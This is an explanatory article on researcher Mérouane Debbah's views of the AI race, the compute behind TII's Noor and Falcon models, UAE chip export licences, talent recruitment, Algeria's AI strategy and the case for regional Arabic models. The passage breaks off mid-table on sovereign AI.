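# Mérouane Debbah on the global AI race, computing power, talent and the future of foundation models

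## Debbah's career and the record of interviews and talks

Mérouane Debbah is a French-Algerian researcher in telecommunications and artificial intelligence. From 2021 to 2023 he led AI research at the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the Abu Dhabi government's applied research centre. During that time TII built Noor, a language model for Arabic, and the first models of the Falcon series, which reached the top of a widely watched ranking of openly available models twice in 2023. He is now a professor at Khalifa University, also in Abu Dhabi. Since 2023 he has spoken publicly about how such models were developed in the Gulf, what it takes to build them, and what will come after them.

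### From Huawei to Khalifa University

Debbah came to AI from telecommunications. According to Khalifa University, he worked at Motorola's laboratory near Paris, a research centre in Vienna and the French institute Eurecom before becoming a full professor at the engineering school CentraleSupélec in 2007. Much of his research was in random matrix theory, the study of large tables of random numbers. Engineers use the theory to predict how a network with many antennas will behave.

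From 2014 to 2021 Debbah was vice-president of the French research centre of Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, and directed two mathematical laboratories there. Despite his seven years at Huawei, he says little about the rivalry between China and the United States in his public statements on AI. His statements do reflect a career spent on networks. When the podcast Convo AI World asked him how far off the next generation of mobile networks was, he said that each generation takes ten years and that this one is meant for 2030. He attributed the long wait to the need for common standards, so that an assistant built on Falcon can understand one built on DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

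Debbah was chief researcher at TII, and a staff page from that period, Technology Innovation Institute's *Prof. Mérouane Debbah*, lists among his responsibilities the AI Cross-Center Unit, which built both Noor and Falcon. His current university profile, Khalifa University's *Merouane Debbah*, says his work led to both models. This is fair but incomplete, since other people also have a claim to credit. In its March 2023 announcement of Falcon, the Technology Innovation Institute (2023) named Ebtesam Almazrouei as project lead for language models, and a press profile in Worldcrunch says Hakim Hacid led Falcon's development. Debbah ran the research centre, which had more than 80 people in 2023. His remarks on how good Falcon was therefore come from one of its builders and need to be checked against independent measurements. He also kept a connection to TII after leaving that job, as event listings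 and his own slides still describe him as a senior AI adviser to the institute in mid-2024.

In 2023 Debbah moved to Khalifa University and founded its 6G Research Center, which works on the generation of mobile networks due around 2030. He has since become senior director of the university's Digital Future Institute. Since the move he has argued that the value in AI lies less in building big general models than in adapting them to particular industries and connecting them to one another. The 6G centre does much the same work, so his argument and his job support each other. On the podcast Debbah said that building Falcon made him realise where the value was, and that this pushed him towards 6G. An outsider can't check whether the view came before the job, but the order probably doesn't matter much, because the argument needs evidence about how people use AI and what they pay for either way.

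Debbah also advises governments. Middle East AI News' *AI stakeholders convene to advance Algeria's national strategy* reports that he heads Algeria's national AI council, which dates from 2023 and recommends policy, including on skills, to two ministers. The trade site AlgeriaTech still described him as the council's head in April 2026, though some biographical notes put the presidency in the past tense. So when he says countries should keep control of the AI they rely on, he is partly describing policy he has helped to write. That work gives him practical knowledge of the subject but also makes him a participant in the debate.

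### The terms Debbah uses

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Repeating that prediction is enough to produce answers, essays and translations. The network's parameters, which hold what it has learned, are numbers that training adjusts slightly with each batch of text to make the correct next token more likely. Noor has 10 billion parameters and the largest Falcon model has 180 billion.

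Training compute is the total calculation that all this nudging takes. For models of this kind engineers usually estimate it as about six arithmetic operations for every parameter and every token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The formula shows why a smaller model doesn't always take much less computation to train. Debbah's TII slides, *The Super Power of (Open Source) Large Language Models*, list OpenAI's GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Falcon 40B has less than a quarter of the parameters but was trained on a trillion tokens, so its total is 2.4 × 10²³. That is about three quarters of GPT-3's total, which matches the 75 percent TII gives.

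A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to particular uses. In the slides, Debbah describes three steps: collecting and cleaning a broad body of data, training at very large scale, and adapting the resulting model to end tasks. These tasks need not involve language, and his examples are computer vision, cybersecurity and proteins. The most common way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of data. On the podcast, Debbah compares the model to an MIT graduate who has passed hard exams in mathematics and physics and then has to learn from mentors and internships how to do a job made up of meetings and PowerPoint. TelecomGPT, his later model for the telecommunications industry, was developed this way.

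An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Debbah usually says "open source", as most of the industry does, but that term implies more openness. Open-source software comes with everything others need to inspect and rebuild it, whereas a developer can publish a model's parameters but keep the training data private or attach conditions. For example, anyone who wants the Falcon 180B files must accept the Technology Innovation Institute's own licence and an acceptable use policy, according to the institute's model card, *Falcon-180B*.

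### Noor and Falcon, 2022 to 2023

Noor came first, but sources disagree about when it was released. On the podcast in 2025, Debbah said that the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) had released it "already end of 2021". The Technology Innovation Institute (2022) announced the launch on 13 April 2022, describing a model of 10 billion parameters built with the company LightOn on 128 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Debbah's TII slides and the biography in his keynote abstract, *Large Language Models for wireless*, also give April 2022. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022), which Debbah co-wrote, still called Noor "an ongoing project" in May 2022, with models of up to 13 billion parameters planned.

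April 2022 is the date to use for Noor, because an announcement from the time supports it. The earlier date rests on a remark Debbah made in conversation about four years afterwards. He may have been thinking of an internal version, since work was presumably well under way by the end of 2021, or he may have misremembered. The difference of a few months does not affect the account of Noor, but it is a reason to be careful with other dates and figures he gives from memory.

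Falcon 40B also has two dates, and they mark a change in policy. TII announced the model on 15 March 2023 as "proprietary", recommending it to companies and governments that wanted to keep their data on their own machines. Ten weeks later, on 25 May, LBCI's *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023) reported that the emirate was making Falcon available for research and commercial use. The news list of ATRC, the government council to which TII belongs, lists Falcon as leading the rankings on 29 May and as royalty-free on 31 May. Debbah's biographies merge these events, describing a model released in March 2023 that was the top-ranked open-source model "upon its release". The order matters to anyone citing Falcon as a case of openness planned from the start, because TII opened the model only after announcing it as proprietary.

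Falcon 180B followed on 6 September 2023. The Technology Innovation Institute (2023) reported that the model had 180 billion parameters, was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens of text, and ranked first among pretrained open models on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts and ranks AI models. The announcement quotes Faisal Al Bannai, who headed ATRC, and Almazrouei, by then acting chief researcher, but not Debbah, who moved to Khalifa University that year.

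The leaderboard on which Falcon placed first scored models on exam-like questions. Debbah himself said in 2025 that such tests are "very far from how they are used in production", and gave the example of a person who wants an email to sound more professional. Falcon also placed lower when closed models were included. *Falcon-180B*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, puts it 6th of 23 at release, which is still a strong result for an institute with no earlier standing in the field. It now ranks 213th of 248 on the same index, so anything Debbah said in 2023 or 2024 about Falcon's position is out of date.

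### What survives of the interviews and talks

Only one of Debbah's appearances survives as a full transcript, and it is a late one. His earliest statements are quotations in press releases. For Noor's launch in April 2022, he said that TII had "expanded the scope of the modern standard Arabic model". For Falcon's in March 2023, he named education, healthcare, film production and computer graphics as fields that language models would affect, and called Falcon "just the start of a new journey". Press offices commonly draft or approve such quotations, so they are weak evidence of what a person thinks. Neither quotation mentions competition, chips or recruiting. The comparisons with GPT-3 and Google's models in the Falcon release belong to TII and Almazrouei, not to Debbah.

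The TII slides on open-source models are undated, but the talk very likely took place between late May and early September 2023, because Debbah is still chief researcher, "open source" is in the title, and Falcon 40B is the newest model shown. The page on Falcon closely repeats TII's publicity. It gives both one trillion tokens and a dataset of five trillion as the model's training data, probably because TII collected five trillion and used one. Another slide wrongly expands LLM as "Language-based Learning Machine", which suggests that somebody put the deck together in a hurry. The slides are good evidence of which topics Debbah chose to present to a general audience, but not of any particular figure. The abstract for the keynote on wireless networks, apparently also from 2023, adds only the claim that generative AI is a turning point.

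No recording or transcript has come to light for three appearances Debbah made in the spring of 2024. For a keynote on 1 May at IWCIT, a workshop on communication and information theory, he planned to spend an hour on how TII built the Falcon series and on the challenges and opportunities of open models, according to his abstract, *Large Language Models* (Debbah, 2024). A week later he was a discussant at a roundtable on skills in Dubai, for which CFTE's *Future Skills Forum* (2024) gives only his biography. On 6 June he joined Reda Nidhakou, acting head of ATRC's investment arm VentureOne, for an hour-long online panel. INSEAD's notice, *Open Source AI, Ecosystems & National Adaptation* (2024), invites the audience to learn how powerful AI can emerge away from the usual centres of innovation, but this is the business school's advertising, and Debbah may not have put it that way. No transcript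 of his appearance on another podcast, Tech Buzzar, has come to light either. The gap matters most for the roundtable and the panel, where he was most likely to have discussed talent and competition between countries.

In July 2024, Debbah presented TelecomGPT at the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. His slides use the headings "2023: the generative AI race" and "2023: the 6G race", the closest any of these documents comes to the language of a global contest. Under the headings, the slides list new models and Falcon's results, but they don't identify the competitors or explain what winning would mean. One slide describes Falcon as "currently at the top" of the Hugging Face leaderboard, which appears to be text left over from September 2023, so other claims in the deck may also be older than its date.

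The transcript is from the Convo AI World podcast. The episode page, Convo AI World's *AI at the Edge* (2025), dates the episode to 8 October 2025 and gives its length as about 40 minutes. The interview is by far the best source for Debbah's views, because he explains at length and in his own words why a translated answer is not the same as an Arabic one, why phones may lose their apps and why rankings mislead. But the conversation is friendly, and the host, Viniit Mehta, who works for the voice AI company Agora, never presses him on a claim. Debbah several times mentions the part Agora can play in the future he describes. Readers should keep this connection in mind when he praises voice interfaces. He mentions recruiting only briefly, in his closing remarks.

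The last item is *From TelecomGPT to sovereign AI*, an interview published in the Lebanese newspaper An-Nahar on 26 December 2025. It covers more ground than the podcast, including national control of AI and the slow spread of regional models, but it has only two short direct quotations. The rest is paraphrase, and only some of it is marked "Debbah said", so it is often hard to tell his views from the newspaper's interpretation. The article clearly attributes to him the definition of sovereignty as control over data, training, deployment and governance, but not the list of practical measures that follows. It also reports that Google's Gemini named him among five Arab figures who shaped technology in 2025, though this was a chatbot's answer to a question rather than an award. Nothing comparable has turned up in the Algerian press, in French or Arabic.

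## The AI race and access to computing power

The "generative AI race" and "6G race" in Debbah's July 2024 slides are races between technologies. No statement by him about the rivalry between the United States and China, or about American controls on chip exports, has been found in English, French or Arabic. The lack of a statement on the export controls matters more, because they have determined how much computing power the country where he works can buy.

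### What Debbah means by a race

In his slides on generative AI, Debbah comes closest to discussing competitors when he compares Falcon with PaLM, Chinchilla, LLaMA 2 and Inflection-1. All four models come from American companies or their subsidiaries, and he includes no Chinese model in the comparison. The part on 6G covers competition even less, with a mention of a "kick-off race" and a page of network performance measures.

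His other remarks on competition are also about products and companies. In the older TII slides, Debbah describes a market in which a few major players support hundreds of startups. When he told Convo AI World that "competition is good", he was talking about benchmarks, which he thinks push developers to build better products. His An-Nahar interview comes a little closer to politics. According to the newspaper's paraphrase, he expects the winners to be those who control the software that coordinates many agents, and he counts telecom operators, cloud providers and "sovereign platforms" among them. A sovereign platform could belong to a state, but he doesn't name any.

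Foreign policy writers use the word "race" differently. Carchidi and Soliman (2024), in *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race*, define it as states' efforts to become world leaders in managing AI, from basic research to commercial products, military uses and international rules. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applies the same idea to Debbah's own field. Its *6G and AI* warns that if the United States and its partners don't lead in building the new networks around the world, "then China surely will". Debbah helped write the UAE's 6G strategy with the national telecoms regulator, but he mentioned no rival country when he discussed that work in Khalifa University's *Beyond the network* (2025).

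It would be a mistake to read much into this. There is no evidence that Debbah is avoiding the subject, and nobody asked him about it in the surviving interviews, though he has good reasons to be careful after seven years at Huawei and while advising institutions that need American chips. He may also find the national framing unhelpful, as some specialists do. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the framing obscures real differences, since private investment drives American AI while state planning drives China's.

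Faisal Al Bannai, who headed the council overseeing TII, called DeepSeek's success "fantastic news" because it showed that small teams and "agile countries" could still make an impact (Harris, 2025, *UAE to launch DeepSeek-inspired AI models*). Debbah has said nothing similar on the record, so this view can't be attributed to everyone behind Falcon.

### The remark about DeepSeek

Debbah comes closest to discussing China in his remarks on Convo AI World about the common standards that 6G needs. He wanted a standard under which "my agent could talk to a Chinese agent", and gave the example of one agent based on Falcon and another on DeepSeek. His second example was an Apple phone running a model from the French company Mistral and a Samsung phone running ChatGPT. He also asked why the agents' common language should be English and not Chinese or Russian.

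DeepSeek appears in the passage as an example of a system that someone else built, so the passage is weak evidence for any view on world politics. However, a person who wanted to keep Chinese AI out of global networks would be unlikely to have chosen that example.

A country like the UAE could try to lead the world in AI, take part by building some models of its own, or make sure it can connect with whatever others build. Debbah's recent remarks most support connecting. He said on the podcast that the future is "not so much in basically building the models" but in the infrastructure between them.

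There are also decent reasons to take part in the race. Debbah recalled finding "missing spots" when he arrived in Abu Dhabi, such as the lack of an Arabic model, and said Falcon mattered because it showed what the region could do. He also said India had been late to build language models because it had too little digitised text, though it had plenty of clever people. He did not mention chips in that explanation, which is odd given the chips Falcon required.

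The evidence that he wants the UAE to lead is weak. He is clearly proud that Falcon topped a ranking, but he describes this as something that happened in 2023 and brought the country attention. The strongest claim, that the Falcon models "positioned the UAE as a global leader" in generative AI, comes from his Khalifa University profile, and university profiles tend to be promotional.

### The computation behind Falcon

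Training a model takes far more computing power than connecting to one, and Falcon gives a good idea of how much. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives these totals:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 40B | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.78 × 10²⁴ |

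The first two totals match the 75 percent in Debbah's slides. In its launch release, the Technology Innovation Institute also said that Falcon 40B used 40 percent of Chinchilla's training compute. That figure is also consistent with Chinchilla's total of 5.9 × 10²³ operations, calculated from its 70 billion parameters and the 1.4 trillion tokens DeepMind trained it on.

Falcon 180B has 4.5 times as many parameters as Falcon 40B, and TII trained it on 3.5 times as many tokens. Because these factors multiply, training it took almost 16 times as much computation.

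*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023), the team's own paper, reports 2,800 petaflop-days for Falcon 40B and 43,500 for Falcon 180B. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the totals are 2.42 × 10²³ and 3.76 × 10²⁴ operations, within one percent of the table. The team may well have used the same rule of thumb, and Debbah co-wrote the paper, so the agreement mostly shows that the arithmetic is correct.

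Hours of chip use are a better test because a team can read them off its bills. In the 2024 slides, Debbah reports 4,096 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, and about 7 million GPU-hours. If 3.78 × 10²⁴ operations took 7 million GPU-hours, each chip averaged about 150 trillion operations a second. Nvidia rates the A100, the chip TII used, at a maximum of 312 trillion for this kind of arithmetic. One would expect a well-managed training run to reach about half the maximum, so the 7 million figure is believable.

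Dividing 7 million hours by 4,096 chips gives 1,709 hours, or 71 days. The run must have lasted longer, because Almazrouei and colleagues planned to enlarge the cluster during training and report 4,096 chips only as its peak.

TII rented these machines from Amazon, and Almazrouei and colleagues say they did so to save money. They chose the version of the A100 with less memory, which was cheaper and easier to get. They also accepted connections between chips that carried 50 gigabits a second, compared with 200 in the best clusters, and wrote their own training software, Gigatron, partly to cope with the slower links. If a chip-hour cost between one and four dollars, the main run cost between $7 million and $28 million. That excludes salaries, data and experiments, but even several times as much would be a small sum for Abu Dhabi.

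In 2023 a rich government with a capable team could produce a model near the front of the field without building a data centre. TII had announced Noor, trained on 128 chips, in April 2022, and less than 18 months later it released Falcon 180B, trained on up to 32 times as many. That jump took money, but it also depended on two American companies, Nvidia, which designed the chips, and Amazon, which owned the machines. If either had refused, or if the US government had told them to, TII would have had no obvious alternative source of the same capacity. In his slides, Debbah rightly presents the Amazon run as an achievement but doesn't mention this dependence. His later definition of sovereign AI includes control over training, and by that standard Falcon 180B was only partly sovereign.

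### American chip licences and the UAE

The dependence became much more visible over the next three years. The American government regulates exports of advanced chips through licences, which it has used to influence its partners as well as to restrict China. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* says the Biden administration offered American computing power "with strings attached", hoping to draw countries like the UAE away from Chinese technology. Carchidi and Soliman see the partnership between Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 as the clearest case. Washington wanted the partnership to bring the UAE closer but also wanted to control what was exported, and the partners scaled back their initial plans.

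The US and the UAE agreed on a much larger supply in May 2025. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* put the reported quota at 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42. The chips were slow to arrive. NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* reports that the first licences went to American companies with facilities in the UAE, including Oracle, and that G42 got none. Those licences came only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States.

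In November 2025, G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each received U.S. approval to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that the approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42's allocation is more than eight times the number of chips TII had for Falcon, and each chip is far faster than an A100. Even if each did only five times the work of an A100, a team with all 35,000 could repeat the Falcon 180B run in under two days. But according to Middle East AI News, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said the first chips under the U.S.-UAE agreement arrived only in May 2026, a year after the two governments made it.

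In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which handles export controls for the US Commerce Department, relaxed the rules for the UAE by moving it into a more favoured group of countries. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American firms operating in the UAE, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, no longer need licences for AI chips.

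This greatly improves the UAE's access but does not make it independent. The buyer and every end user must be on a list that the American government keeps, according to the law firm Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). The reasons for the change were also political. Freifeld reports that the Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the United States. A later administration could weigh those factors differently.

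The UAE also depends on Nvidia itself. In November 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) described turmoil at the company as a threat to the Gulf's plans. Eight days later, *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) reported that the same turmoil, along with uncertainty about American policy, could give the region's technology companies an advantage. Both could be right, since a company that rents out computing power may gain from a shortage that hurts its customers.

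### Whether computation is still the bottleneck

Debbah said on Convo AI World that the bottleneck in AI is "not anymore on the computation and the results" but on the "interconnect", meaning how AI systems communicate with one another. The remark is surprising given that when the episode came out in October 2025, G42, based in the same city as his university, did not yet have permission to buy its chips.

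If he meant that countries and companies can now train large models without worrying about computing power, he was wrong. The UAE promised to invest in the United States to get chips, which it wouldn't have needed to do if they were plentiful. The claim also conflicts with his earlier work. In 2023, Almazrouei and colleagues, including Debbah, wrote that the methods that make the best use of computing power win in the end, and that adding more of it had proved far more reliable than waiting for a research breakthrough. He may have changed his mind over the next two years, but the host didn't ask.

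A more charitable reading is that he was talking about using AI. He had just said that its value lies in applying models in particular industries, and a firm that already has a good model may well find it harder to make its agent deal reliably with another firm's. This is plausible, but his own example doesn't support it. He imagined sending a description of a film instead of the film itself, so that a model at the other end could recreate it, and complained that this might take minutes or hours. Nearly all of that wait is computation, so a faster network would barely shorten it. He also said that large models are extremely hard to fit on a phone and would drain its battery, and these too are limits on computing power.

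The best evidence for Debbah's view is the progress of open-weight models. In 2023 Almazrouei and colleagues estimated that open models were about 18 months behind closed ones in training compute. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. It put the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

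The figures of 18 and three aren't directly comparable, because the older one compares computation and Raschka's compares test scores. The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. Still, a government that trains no models can now download one that was close to the best on sale a few months ago. It needs chips to run the model but can skip the expensive training, which makes Debbah's advice to work on adapting and connecting models look sensible.

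Somebody still has to do that training, though, and Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops Kimi, is short of chips. Chinese companies had been getting round export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. A Falcon agent that only exchanged messages with a DeepSeek agent would not seem to fall under the rule. An Emirati data centre that ran DeepSeek's agents for the company might, if it supplied enough computing power.

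According to unnamed sources cited in *The Business Times* that month, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The three-month gap would then probably widen, and the shortage of computing power would indirectly affect countries that had counted on downloading these models.

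## Talent, regional language models and national control of AI

Abu Dhabi had to bring in people as well as chips, and Debbah was one of them. In his closing remarks on Convo AI World, he said people don't realise how much the UAE has changed since 2017, when it appointed its first minister of AI. He said "talent attraction" and infrastructure had changed most. He has said little else in public about recruiting. In the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Member Highlight* (2024), he talks about training young engineers and the difficulty of funding a research group, but not about how Abu Dhabi persuades people to come.

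### Who came to Abu Dhabi

The minister was Omar al Olama, a 27-year-old civil servant who, according to Worldcrunch, courted foreign researchers, backed by a great deal of oil money. Alessandro Borgogna, who oversees Abu Dhabi's agency for foreign investment, told the site that the plan was to buy the best equipment, open laboratories, fund entrepreneurs and offer foreigners "dream living conditions". A young engineer from Paris who had just joined TII gave the salary as the reason.

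Faisal Al Bannai said in Gulf News' *UAE will recruit best talent from anywhere, even the moon* that government research centres had traditionally had to fill most posts with nationals, but that the UAE had dropped this policy. Foreign researchers can also get ten-year visas.

TII's AI team grew quickly. *Abu Dhabi to open AI research centre to drive high-tech innovation* (Warner, 2021) reported a plan to reach 50 staff in 2022. By 2023 the centre Debbah ran had more than 80 people, though it may have absorbed other teams by then. In *Welcoming Outstanding AI and Engineering Talent at Technology Innovation Institute!*, TII also advertised through the IEEE Information Theory Society for post-docs and senior researchers in AI and telecoms. Information theory is close to Debbah's own field, so his name may well have helped recruitment.

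Many of the recruits were French. Worldcrunch reports that Hakim Hacid, who now leads TII's AI research, specialised in hiring straight from French schools, and that people in Abu Dhabi joke that the Falcon has the DNA of a rooster, France's national emblem. LightOn, TII's partner on Noor, is also French.

Debbah is right that talented people came, but the minister's role is harder to establish. Hacid moved to the Gulf in 2014, three years before the appointment. Good pay and new laboratories would have attracted researchers without a minister, although a minister may have helped to secure the money for them. Worldcrunch's figure of 20,000 computer scientists specialised in AI doesn't show whether the minister made a difference, because it comes with no earlier figure for comparison and no count of those who left.

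Keeping people may be the harder task. The Emirati AI sector depends on foreign talent, though Worldcrunch goes too far in saying it does so "exclusively". TII already employed 100 Emiratis in 2021, according to Warner, and Ebtesam Almazrouei, who led the Falcon project, is Emirati. Worldcrunch compares the situation to that of Kuwait, which never regained its appeal after the first Gulf War.

The UAE's long-term answer is to train its own researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which it created in 2019. The university's president, Eric Xing, moved there from Carnegie Mellon in 2020. He told Goldman (2025), in *What Eric Xing's Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase*, that many leading engineers of Chinese origin reached that level only after studying and working in the United States. If he is right about how much place matters, Abu Dhabi can produce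 first-rate people but can also lose them to places with more exciting work.

### Working inside the lab

Debbah says more about how companies should work with researchers than about how countries should hire them. On the podcast he argued that what the public sees comes from work that began a year or two earlier. A company that waits for the demonstration at GITEX, Dubai's big technology fair, is too late, because all its competitors have seen it too. He advised companies to be "always inside the lab, not outside the lab", so that they can learn what researchers expect to finish in 18 months and plan around it. He made an exception for anyone with unlimited money, though he thought even they might be too late.

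Falcon seems to be an example of that exception. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, about two years before TII announced Noor and three before Falcon. Abu Dhabi had already seen what GPT-3 demonstrated, and it caught up by renting chips and hiring specialists.

Debbah's advice is sensible, within limits, for a company without a government's budget. He pointed out that AI researchers now post their papers openly before review, which shortens any head start. Some of the most important laboratories also belong to companies like OpenAI, which have little reason to show customers unfinished work. University laboratories are easier to enter. Debbah runs one and works with industrial partners, so he has an interest in companies following his advice.

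### Algeria's plans for skills

Algeria wants to keep the kind of people Abu Dhabi recruits. The AI council that Debbah heads includes experts from home and abroad, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Algeria*. ENSIA, the country's national AI school, says the council's tasks include designing training programmes. When Algeria presented its AI strategy in December 2024, Debbah told the state news agency that the strategy's six areas included "building local expertise", according to Ecofin Agency's *Algeria Unveils AI Strategy to Boost Digital Transformation* (2024).

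Algeria has many students, though sources disagree about what they study. Middle East AI News reports 57,702 computer science students and, separately, 74 master's programmes in AI. New Lines Institute's *Why Algeria Is Positioned To Become North Africa's AI Leader* reports that all 57,702 are in the AI programmes. That would mean about 780 students in each, which is hard to believe, so Middle East AI News is probably correct.

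The government aims to train 500,000 specialists in information technology by 2030, almost nine times the present number of computer science students. New Lines Institute estimates the cost of developing skills at $550 million to $850 million. Even if all of that were spent on the 500,000 specialists, it would be only $1,100 to $1,700 per person. That might pay for a short course, like the free ones at the skills centre that AlgeriaTech says opened in Sétif in February 2025, but it would not pay to train many people who could build a model like Falcon.

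Progress on the strategy has also been slower than some accounts suggest. AlgeriaTech dates its adoption to December 2024, but the Government of Algeria's *Contribution by Algeria to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), a submission to a United Nations commission on science and technology, describes it as still "in the process of adoption" in November 2025. Ministers were reviewing a draft as late as 25 May 2026, according to Radio Algérie's *Government Meeting* (2026). Saada (2026), in *Kamel Baddari Launches Implementation of Algeria's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, reported that officials had begun to carry it out by early August, with intensive training among the priorities.

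Algeria also hopes to reduce its brain drain, according to Njoya's *National AI Program Positions Algeria for Digital Growth*. In June 2026 it brought together 31 scientists to found a council for Algerian researchers abroad (Radio Algérie, *Inaugural Meeting of the Supreme Council for the National Scientific Community Abroad*, 2026). Debbah is not among the few scientists named in the announcement. The higher education minister called such researchers "a strategic asset comparable to the country's natural resources" (quoted in Saada, *Baddari Launches High Council of Algeria's Scientific Community Abroad*, 2026). Mohamed Bouhicha, the ministry's head of research, said they could contribute by returning or by working remotely (Radio Algérie, *Bouhicha*, 2026).

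Debbah's own arrangement fits that second route. He works in Abu Dhabi and advises Algiers, and AlgeriaTech calls his double role "a signal, not a weakness" because the strategy counts on Algerians abroad. This is a reasonable way to divide his own time, but the two roles conflict when a gifted graduate in Algiers has to choose between a post at home and a much better paid one in the Gulf. Debbah praises the UAE for attracting talent, but the UAE competes with Algeria for that talent. Nothing in his public statements suggests that he recruits Algerians for Abu Dhabi, though he hasn't said how Algeria should compete either. Joint doctorates that kept students partly in Algeria would be one way to make his two jobs support each other.

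### The argument for regional models

People often tell Debbah that an Arabic model is unnecessary because they can translate an Arabic question into English, give it to ChatGPT and translate the answer back. On the podcast, he concedes that this works and that the translation is good, but he objects that the result reads like "an English guy speaking in Arabic". For example, a report will cite Mark Twain, who means little to most Arab readers, and a picture of a wedding will probably include a church.

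Debbah argues that a region needs models trained on its own texts, because a model takes its cultural references from its training text and most text online is in English. He adds that translating an answer changes its words but not its cultural references.

The first premise follows from how these models work. A model that predicts likely text will, when a request leaves the setting open, fall back on the settings it has met most often. For the wedding picture:

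chance of a church = sum over all settings of (chance of that setting × chance of a church in that setting)

Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of the wedding pictures in the training data come from places where half of such pictures show a church, and that the other 20 percent show none. A request for "a wedding" then produces a church 40 percent of the time. If the user asks for a wedding in Algiers, the first group has much less influence on the result and the churches mostly disappear. The model could already produce other kinds of weddings, but its default for a general request was poor.

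A question asked in Arabic gives a clue to its setting, and that clue is lost if the question is first translated into English. Debbah's argument is therefore strong against translating questions into English and the answers back, but much weaker against asking a general model directly in Arabic, which anyone can now do. To show that a region needs its own model, he would have to show that general models still default to Mark Twain when the question comes in Arabic, and he offers no evidence on that.

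The second premise is sound, and Debbah's explanation for it is partly economic: putting text and images online requires a connection, which costs money in many African countries. This explanation fits Algeria, where New Lines Institute counts 10.4 million people without internet access in 2023, but it hardly applies to the Gulf, where almost everybody is online. English text is also useful for training an Arabic model. Hacid writes in *Falcon-H1 Arabic* that TII trained its recent Arabic model on a mix of Arabic, English and other languages to support scientific reasoning and general knowledge. The third premise holds for ordinary translation, though a user can ask a capable model to replace the foreign references as well.

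The main obstacle is getting text in the local language. Much of it exists only on paper, which Debbah says is why India started late. Speech is harder to collect because someone has to record it first, and a voice model must also handle intonation and speaking speed. Testing such a model requires paying people from the country to talk to it and rate it. Dialects make the problem worse, he says, because there are many of them and little data for each. Noor's launch publicity was about modern standard Arabic, the formal written language, which few people speak at home.

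These difficulties lead Debbah to qualify his conclusion. For Arabic and similar languages, he says, developers should fine-tune an existing foundation model rather than build one from scratch. This claim is much narrower than "a region needs its own model", and more persuasive. Fine-tuning can change a model's defaults with relatively little computing power, and both of his examples show poor defaults. It is less effective at adding knowledge that the original training text lacked, such as the vocabulary of a poorly documented dialect.

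His successor at TII, Hacid, instead argues for an "Arabic-first" approach, with data processing, filtering and dialect coverage designed for Arabic from the start. He says that Falcon-H1 Arabic learned from Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf and Maghrebi Arabic, and that its 34-billion-parameter version beats much larger models on Arabic tests, including some of cultural understanding. If so, that would be a good reason to collect local data. But Hacid is describing his own institute's product, and he credits the result to a new architecture and further training as well as to the data, so the scores can't show how much the Arabic-first approach contributed. They also come from the kind of test that Debbah considers far from ordinary use. A better comparison would give the same everyday requests, in Arabic and without naming a country, to a regional model, a fine-tuned general model and an unmodified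 one, and ask Arab readers to judge the answers.

The model card for Falcon 180B lists English, German, Spanish and French as its main languages, but not Arabic. Falcon made Abu Dhabi known in AI, but it was a national model rather than a regional one, and by Debbah's argument it should have had the same trouble with weddings as ChatGPT.

### What sovereign AI requires

A country might want its own model for reasons unrelated to culture. Debbah's reason is sovereignty, or control at every stage from data to governance, though he told An-Nahar that this does not mean isolation. Control is difficult to combine with openness because a country that isn't isolated will rent or buy some of what it needs. This difficulty arises with Falcon 180B, which TII trained on Amazon's cloud, and with a country that follows Debbah's advice and fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model.

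| Stage | National model trained on a foreign cloud | Foreign open-weight model fine-tuned at home |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The country chooses it | The foreign developer chose most of it |
| Training | The country directs it, on machines a foreign company can withdraw | The foreign developer did most of it |
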